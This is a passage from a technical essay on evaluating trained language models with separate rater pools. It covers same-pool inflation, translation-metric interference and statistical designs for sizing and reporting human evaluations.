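A single model judge is more consistent than a group of people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate a human pool with 13 simulated raters, which used different OpenAI models, prompt wording and examples. For training data, they also reversed 25% of the choices at random. The simulated pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time.

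The random reversals affected the result. With human raters or the noisy simulated pool, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, the win rate never fell. The researchers measured variability of 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for the single prompt. A reward model makes fewer errors when it learns from consistent labels, so the policy had fewer errors to exploit. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have wrongly concluded that optimisation could safely continue for much longer.

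AlpacaFarm's main result was that the simulated pool ranked training methods almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In one procedure, simulated raters provided the ratings for both training and evaluation, and in the other, crowdworkers provided both. The rankings could agree even if each procedure inflated its own results. A smaller test, in which people judged models trained on simulated ratings, is more informative here. All win rates are against an older OpenAI model.

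| Model | Simulated raters judge | People judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Then trained on the noisy simulated pool's ratings | 46.8% | 43% |
| Then trained on people's ratings | — | 55.1% |

Training the model on simulated raters' ratings improved it by 10 points according to those same raters, but people saw no improvement. The two results differ by about 11 points, roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random noise in the training labels can't explain the difference either, because the simulated raters did rate the model higher after training. The researchers had also used simulated ratings to tune the model's settings, which would further inflate the simulated raters' scores.

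The gains from training on ratings from the single GPT-4 prompt did carry over to people, who gave that model a win rate of 50%. The failure was therefore specific to this simulated pool, not common to model judges in general. The main results don't include simulated ratings of the model trained on people's ratings, which would complete the crossed design. AlpacaFarm's raters are also long out of date, although AlpacaEval still uses its 805 test instructions.

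### Translation metrics that select and score

Machine translation is another test because researchers can compare automatic raters with careful human ones. A translation metric is a program that scores translations, and the better ones are neural networks trained on human ratings. In a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system generates many candidate translations and picks the one that the metric scores as most similar, on average, to the others. Researchers have often used the same metric, or a related one, to score the result.

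Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They had one system write 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence, then used different metrics to select one. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
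|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each neural metric gave its highest score to its own selections. An earlier study of how COMET relates to human opinion suggests that when a new system gains more than 1 point, people normally prefer it more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT and chrF scored COMET's selections below the original translations. In the other language pairs, COMET and BLEURT each scored the other's selections above the originals, so a developer who used BLEURT as a separate check would have confirmed the gain.

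Human ratings suggest that such confirmation can be wrong. In a 2024 translation competition, the organisers used two automatic metrics other than COMET to rank the systems. A system that selected its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs, but people did not rank it first in all 11. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had raters mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected by a single metric from 128 candidates were generally no better than the model's ordinary output. In some cases the raters judged them significantly worse, while other neural metrics scored them significantly better.

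In one Chinese sentence, a seller had not yet shipped an item and could send it that afternoon. Two neural metrics selected a fluent translation in which the seller didn't have it in stock, while two other metrics scored that translation lower than the ordinary output. This may be why combining metrics worked better. When Kovacs and colleagues ranked candidates by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, people significantly preferred the result to the ordinary output. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a passage, so a rater's strictness affected them all.

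Correcting the scores afterwards is harder. Pombal and colleagues trained a program to predict, from other metrics, what COMET would have scored if it had not selected the translations. Across all systems, the corrected scores had an average agreement with human rankings of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, the figures were 0.685 and 0.678. The correction therefore increased agreement with the human rankings only slightly.

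### From one model to a pool of people

These experiments show that a model can pick up a rater's habits and score higher with that rater as a result, which makes same-pool inflation among human raters more plausible. They also suggest the effect will be larger when raters write the sample answers and when a few raters supply most of the data.

The percentages don't apply to InstructGPT. In Li's main experiment, one model with fixed habits wrote every answer that a student model learned from. About 40 people wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, so their individual tastes would partly average out, leaving mainly the tastes they shared.

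Using several model judges doesn't necessarily average out their biases. AlpacaFarm's 13 raters all ran on OpenAI models and favoured answers from the model that was judging. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four model judges it compared favoured longer answers and one did not. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used one model to score answers during training and three models from different vendors to evaluate the results, but notes that even these judges may share biases.

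Model judges and human raters may also share preferences. If training led the model judges in Jha's study to lean towards crowd workers' judgments, such a judge would be a weak check on an assistant trained on crowd workers' ratings, even though the judge itself was never trained on those ratings.

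## How to design and analyse an evaluation with separate raters

Before recruiting a second pool of raters, a developer has to decide whose judgement the evaluation should estimate. Trained contractors who reliably judge what their employer wants may still misjudge what its customers want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule them. In the evidence model, raters supply information the designers lack, either about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, raters are entitled to decide, because they represent the wider population and the designers have agreed to give their decisions weight.

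Coyne is concerned with training data, but the distinction also helps in choosing evaluation raters.

| Role | Who should evaluate | How to check the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers, or people who judge as they would | Agreement with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant expertise | Agreement with one another |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of the community | Not by agreement, since communities disagree |
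| Authority | A random, representative sample of the population | Not by agreement, for the same reason |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened for contractors who agreed with them. The most direct held-out test would then have the researchers rate new outputs without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI's held-out raters, who were not screened, tested instead whether people outside the project also liked the model. The model might have learned the researchers' preferences perfectly even if these raters had disliked it.

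Screening raters for agreement with the designers suits the extension model. But it defeats the purpose when raters are supposed to represent a community, because it removes people who disagree with the designers.

Coyne recommends separate rating procedures for different qualities of an answer. For example, the designers could decide on tone, experts on accuracy, a community sample on offensiveness, and a representative public on whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. The wording of the question can also affect whose standard raters apply. Asking which answer best fits company policy encourages them to think like the designers, while asking what most people would find offensive does not. Coyne suspects that vaguer instructions, such as InstructGPT's request for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs, leave raters unsure whose standard to apply, and that this may partly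 explain why they disagree. This explanation is untested, but two pools of raters who interpreted a vague question differently would report different gains even if they had the same taste.

### When the training rater is the right judge

A personal assistant should suit the person who uses it. If that person likes bullet points, a model that has learned to write them is a better assistant, even if a second pool of raters dislikes them. In the earlier notation, the user's taste $b_A$ becomes part of the quality $q$.

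The same is true of the lawyer in charge of a document search. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) explains that a senior attorney supervises the search and certifies the result to the court, so a junior reviewer who disagrees with the attorney has made an error. Webber tested whether written guidance could make someone else an adequate substitute for the attorney. Two high-school interns judged emails from a test collection, some with a short statement of the topic and some with five pages of guidelines written by the attorney. Webber measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the longer guidelines, one intern's agreement with the attorney rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and Webber found no significant improvement.

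When the students then reviewed emails together, their agreement with each other rose from about 0.52 to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the attorney was still only 0.67 to 0.69. The experiment had only two students and one topic, so it can't show how well instructions work in general, but it does show that raters can agree almost completely with each other while agreeing much less with the person whose judgement counts.

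A developer who evaluates with the training rater still has to hold out several things:

- **Requests.** The rater should judge answers to new prompts, because a model may have memorised what this person liked about the old ones.
- **Votes that chose the model.** If the rater picked the best of ten versions, the score should come from later votes, which remove the part of the lead that was luck.
- **The occasion.** Someone who rated in a hurry one afternoon may judge differently a month later, so the test should include a later session and some repeated comparisons.
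- **Facts.** A user who approves of a wrong answer still has a wrong answer, so factual claims need a check that doesn't depend on approval.

When the same rater both trains and evaluates a model, the measured gain applies only to that rater. For example, a company that builds an assistant around one executive's ratings can't use that executive's approval to predict what its customers will think.

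### The crossed design

When the evaluation is meant to cover people beyond the training raters, a developer can measure same-pool inflation by training one model on pool $A$'s ratings and another on pool $B$'s, then having both pools rate both models against a common baseline. Let $G_{AB}$ be the gain that pool $B$ reports for the model trained on pool $A$'s ratings, so that the first letter names the training pool. Then

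$$\text{same-pool inflation} = \frac{(G_{AA} - G_{AB}) + (G_{BB} - G_{BA})}{2}$$

The gains in this illustration are invented, in percentage points of win rate.

| | Pool $A$ rates | Pool $B$ rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on $A$ | 14 | 9 |
| Model trained on $B$ | 8 | 11 |

The inflation is $(5 + 3)/2 = 4$ points. A developer who trained only on $A$ and used $B$ as held-out raters would see a drop from 14 to 9 and estimate the inflation at 5 points.

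The extra point comes from a difference between the raters that has nothing to do with training. To see this, write the gain that pool $P$ reports for the model trained on pool $T$ as

$$G_{TP} = m + t_T + l_P + f_T$$

where $m$ is the average gain, $t_T$ is how much better pool $T$'s data are for training, $l_P$ is how generous pool $P$ is to trained models in general, and $f_T$ is a bonus that applies only when $T$ and $P$ are the same pool. A pool that gives every answer a high score, including the baseline's, doesn't affect a gain at all. The generosity $l_P$ covers something narrower, such as a liking for long answers when both trained models write longer answers than the baseline.

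The training term $t_A$ cancels in $G_{AA} - G_{AB}$, which leaves $f_A + l_A - l_B$. Similarly, $G_{BB} - G_{BA}$ leaves $f_B + l_B - l_A$. Adding the two cancels the generosity terms, so half the sum is the average of $f_A$ and $f_B$. In the illustration, pool $A$'s data produced a model 2 points better on average, and pool $A$'s raters were 1 point more generous. The simple held-out comparison counts that 1 point of generosity as inflation.

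The design can't detect a taste that both pools share, so the true inflation may be higher. It gives an average for the two pools and can't show which of them contributed more. It also assumes that pools differ by adding or subtracting points. Suppose there is no inflation, and pool $A$ reports gains of 15 and 10 for the two models. If pool $B$ has the same preferences but chooses at random a fifth of the time, it will report 12 and 8, and the formula will give an inflation of half a point. Repeating some comparisons within each pool would reveal the difference in consistency.

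Training only one model per pool is another weakness, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. Pool $A$ may like a trait that its model acquired by chance. Repeating each run with different random seeds separates these chance differences from what the model learned from the ratings.

How the developer forms the rater pools determines which preferences the design can detect. If one vendor recruits 80 people who are randomly split into two pools, the pools will differ only in their members' individual tastes. If two vendors recruit separately in different countries, the design also detects tastes that come from recruitment, screening and culture. A developer can measure both by randomly splitting the first vendor's raters, training the model on one half's ratings, and having both halves and the second vendor's raters evaluate it. A gap between the two halves'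 ratings points to individual taste, and a further gap for the second vendor's raters points to differences in recruitment or in how generously raters score overall.

An analyst can also compare the two models directly, which needs two win rates instead of four. In the illustration, pool $A$ rates its own model 6 points above the other, and pool $B$ rates the same model 2 points below, so the model trained on $A$ would win about 56% of comparisons with pool $A$ and 48% with pool $B$. Half the difference is again 4 points. Subtracting win rates works only when they are near 50%. Otherwise, the analyst should first convert them to Bradley-Terry ratings.

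### Raters as a random sample

Unless the raters are the only people whose opinion matters, they stand for a larger group, and a different sample from that group would give a different result. The variance of a measured difference between two models is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M}$$

for $R$ raters, $N$ items (prompts, for a language model) and $M$ ratings in total. Here $\sigma_r$ is how much raters differ in their personal preference between the two models, $\sigma_i$ is how much the difference between the models varies from item to item, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining variation in single ratings. As an illustration, take standard deviations of 10, 25 and 40 points.

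| Raters | Items | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 500 | 2,500 | 2.1 points |

Getting ten times as much work from the same five people barely reduces the error, while dividing the original work among 40 people more than halves it. An analyst who ignored the differences between raters would report an error of 1.4 points in both the top and bottom rows. For a personal assistant with one user, leaving out the rater term is correct, because that user isn't a sample from a larger group.

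In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers who tested people on a small set of words often treated those words as if they were the whole language, so their findings might not hold for other words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) made a similar argument about the photographs and other materials used in social psychology experiments, and recommended statistical models that treat both participants and materials as random samples. Evaluators of language models risk making the same mistake with raters. Sadab and Sakhawat describe testing for differences over items alone as near-universal in language research.

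Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. It can help plan how many raters and tasks an evaluation needs. A G study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a single score. A D study then predicts how reliable the average would be with other numbers of raters or tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to writing exams. With two tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding tasks raised both coefficients.

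Sadab and Sakhawat ran a D study on their emoji benchmark. They defined reliability as

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

for $n_r$ annotators and $n_p$ sentences. The variance $\sigma_s^2$ is the real difference between systems, $\sigma_{sr}^2$ is annotators' disagreement about the systems, $\sigma_{ps}^2$ is variation in the systems' relative performance between sentences, and $\sigma_{psr}^2$ is the remainder. Only more annotators can reduce the term in $\sigma_{sr}^2$. The researchers' three annotators gave a reliability of 0.34, and no number of sentences would have raised it to 0.8. They calculate that 27 annotators would be enough with the existing 290 sentences.

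That figure is probably too low. It matches a calculation that treats the whole spread between the systems' average scores as real, although the annotators' disagreement was large enough to produce such a spread by itself. The standard estimate of $\sigma_s^2$ subtracts the part due to disagreement, and here it is negative. We therefore can't conclude from the data that any number of annotators would rank these eight systems reliably.

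### How many raters and how many items

Most published advice on how many raters and items to use comes from simulations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated evaluations in which workers score generated text on a scale. With typical variation, a common design of three workers and 100 items was too small to detect differences reliably, and the paper recommends more workers per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fixed the total number of ratings and varied how many went to each item. It compared a simulated model that reproduced people's labels with a degraded copy. For each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the two apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 raters per item rather than the customary three to five.

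The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on the measure. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), measuring a model's average error against human scores required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. Counting how many items each model won worked better with more items and fewer raters per item.

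*Forest vs Tree* and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* both simulated new ratings for every item, as if no one had rated more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real datasets that identified each rater. In one dataset, 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the test of accuracy gave a p-value of 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters across conversations and 0.019 when it ignored who they were. In another dataset, the same people labelled all the comments in each batch of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

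A developer shouldn't copy these totals for a preference test. In the resampled data, people's labels defined the correct answer, and the worse model had 30% of its labels altered at random. Two versions of an assistant are likely to differ by less than that. But the analysis should still account for who the raters are, because people who favour one model will tend to favour it on many prompts.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) used a real preference test to rank speech synthesisers in Indian languages. Rankings of seven systems stabilised with about 100 raters, and rankings of five with about 200. With 200 raters, adding more test sentences made the scores more precise but did little to stabilise the ranking. The study measured stability against the ranking from all its own raters, so these are the numbers of raters needed to recover that pool's ranking. Another pool might rank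 the systems differently.

Raters sometimes differ little in overall strictness. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three people scored each attribute of the models' code against a fixed rubric, and the variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with a residual variance of 2.80. Differences in strictness cancel anyway when the same people score both models. The random-effects model had no term for a rater who favoured one language model over another, so $\sigma_r$ could still have mattered.

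A pilot is the best way to find out. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, has raters score 30 drawings and uses the correlation $\rho_1$ between two people's ratings of the same drawing to set the number of raters:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{3(1 - \rho_1)}{\rho_1} \right\rceil$$

The number of raters per drawing is the smallest whose average rating reaches a reliability of 0.75 under the Spearman-Brown formula. With a correlation of 0.39 between raters, as in an earlier collection of human drawings, five raters are needed. This rule makes each drawing's score reliable, but not necessarily the difference between two models, because five people can agree on most drawings and still share a liking for one model's style. For a preference test, the pilot should estimate $\sigma_r$ from how much individual raters' win rates vary, after subtracting the variation expected from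 the limited number of comparisons each person made.

**Planning a crossed evaluation.** The same invented standard deviations give a rough size for a test of same-pool inflation. Suppose both pools judge the two models head to head on the same prompts and respond to those prompts in the same way, so that the item term cancels. If each pool has $R$ raters who make $m$ comparisons each, the standard error of the estimated inflation is

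$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}\right)}$$

With 40 raters and 2,500 comparisons per pool, the standard error of the estimated inflation is 1.25 points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 3.5 points at the 5% level. Detecting 2 points would take about 125 raters per pool making 60 comparisons each (15,000 comparisons in total), or 160 raters per pool making 25 each (about 8,000 in total).

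More raters also mean more recruiting and training. If preparing one rater costs as much as $F$ comparisons, the cheapest number of comparisons per rater is $(\sigma_e/\sigma_r)\sqrt{F}$. For $F = 100$, this is 40, and any number from 25 to 60 keeps the cost within about 5% of the minimum.

### Cheaper designs

Training the second model may be the most expensive part of a crossed design. A developer can avoid it by having both pools rate an existing model that was trained on data from neither. If pool $A$ reports a gain of 7 points for that model and pool $B$ reports 6, pool $A$ is 1 point more generous. Subtracting that point from the 5-point drop in the illustration leaves the correct 4 points. The correction works only if the existing model differs from the baseline in much the same ways as the developer's own model does. If pool $A$ is generous to long answers and the existing model writes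 short ones, the correction will not account for that generosity.

Another way to reduce the work is to train two reward models, one for each pool of raters, but no new policies. One existing policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and both pools compare the answers that each reward model scores highest. This can show whether selecting answers with a pool's reward model inflates the results when the same pool evaluates them, although reinforcement learning might exploit a pool's preferences more than selection does.

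Old ratings can help if several people rated the same items. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses one rater's scores as a proxy and other people's scores on the same items as the target. It excludes data without repeated ratings, because one rating can't serve as both. A developer with several scored answers per prompt could take the answers that one rater scored highest and check how other raters scored them. The first rater's scores for these answers will be too high partly by chance, so that rater should score them again. The drop between the first rater's two scores reflects chance, and if other raters' scores are lower still, relative to their usual level, the further drop reflects the first rater's particular taste.

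Showing a rater several outputs at once can save time on each. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored them from 0 to 100. When they saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Translations scored only slightly lower when shown beside a stronger one.

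The layout did affect the ranking, however. The human translation came fifth of ten when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three. Chance may explain part of this difference, since there were only 97 passages, but both pools in a crossed design should still use the same layout.

### What to record and report

A developer needs to identify each rater by the same code throughout training and evaluation. Otherwise nobody can count how many people did both, estimate $\sigma_r$ or tell whether a few people supplied most of the ratings. If two vendors recruit the pools, the vendors should check whether anyone works for both. Jha tried to add two public datasets to the comparison of experts and crowd workers but had to abandon both. In one, each conversation had a single participant, so no two people had rated the same item. The other contained average scores and did not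 identify the annotators.

The codes should not reveal names. A small pool needs extra care because age, nationality and education together may identify someone in a group of 40.

Both pools of raters also need to rate some of the same items. If each pool rates different prompts, a difference between their ratings may only mean that one set of prompts was harder. If the budget doesn't allow both pools to rate everything, a few hundred shared comparisons, with the order of the answers randomised, will show whether one pool is more generous or less consistent.

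An analyst can estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap that draws both raters and items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Pandita and colleagues use this kind of resampling. In a crossed design, the analyst should draw raters separately within each pool and keep all the ratings of anyone drawn. The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when a pool is very small. With five raters, it understates their contribution to the standard error by about 10%, and a 95% interval that depends mainly on those five people should extend about 2.8 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96.

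A report that allows readers to judge the result would include:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement the evaluation is meant to estimate | Readers can tell whether the raters suit the claim |
| How the developer recruited, screened and instructed each pool | Similar procedures can create shared preferences |
| How many people both trained and evaluated the model, or helped to choose the released version | Any of these can inflate the result |
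| Number of raters and the largest individual shares of the ratings | A large pool may depend on a few people |
| Each pool's result, separately | A combined average hides the gap between pools |
| Individual ratings with coded identities | Others can recalculate the margin of error |

Jha adds that anyone who reports how often a model judge agrees with people should say which people. The developer should also decide in advance how large a gap between pools would count as a problem. Jha wrote down such rules before each analysis. One was to report a null result and stop if the two pools' rankings matched closely, rather than add models in search of a reversal. A developer who sees a lower win rate from held-out raters will be tempted to call them careless, which is harder to do if the developer set the rules for excluding raters before anyone saw the results.

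### Cost and scarce experts

The obvious objection is cost. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, plans for two people to rate each of 7,200 responses from twelve systems. This would take about 576 hours at 25 judgements an hour, or about 360 hours with the reductions it proposes. The crossed evaluation would be a substantial expense for detecting a 2-point effect. With 160 people per pool, it would take 320 hours of rating at the same rate, before recruitment and training.

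A developer can get much of the benefit for less money. Dividing 576 hours of rating among 40 people instead of two takes more preparation but no extra rating time, and it greatly reduces the influence of any one person's taste. The developer can also use held-out raters for every important release and run the full crossed design only occasionally, for instance after changing vendors or training methods. Extra spending is most useful when results are close.

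Separating raters is harder when experts are scarce. If only six specialists are available to judge answers about a rare disease, splitting them into two groups of three leaves too few for either training or evaluation. One solution is to keep the experts for evaluation and train on cheaper raters' judgements. This worked in Vinjumur's test with privileged emails, although the choice of emails probably explains part of that result.

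If training also needs the experts, they can take turns being left out. The developer trains six reward models, leaving out a different expert each time, and uses each model to select answers. All six experts rate those answers, and the developer compares the left-out expert's ratings with those of the other five. Over the full rotation, each expert's ratings count on both sides of the comparison, so a strict expert lowers both. The released model can still learn from all six experts. The rotation estimates how much their approval of that model is likely to be inflated, but it doesn't measure any preference that all six share.

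Having few experts also matters less if they make up much of the relevant population. When $R$ raters come from a population of only $P$ people, the variance from the choice of raters is multiplied by about $1 - R/P$. With six of 20 specialists and a $\sigma_r$ of 10 points, the standard error from this source falls from 4.1 points to 3.4. If all 20 took part, this error would be zero for a claim about those specialists, but not for a claim about the doctors who will later join them.
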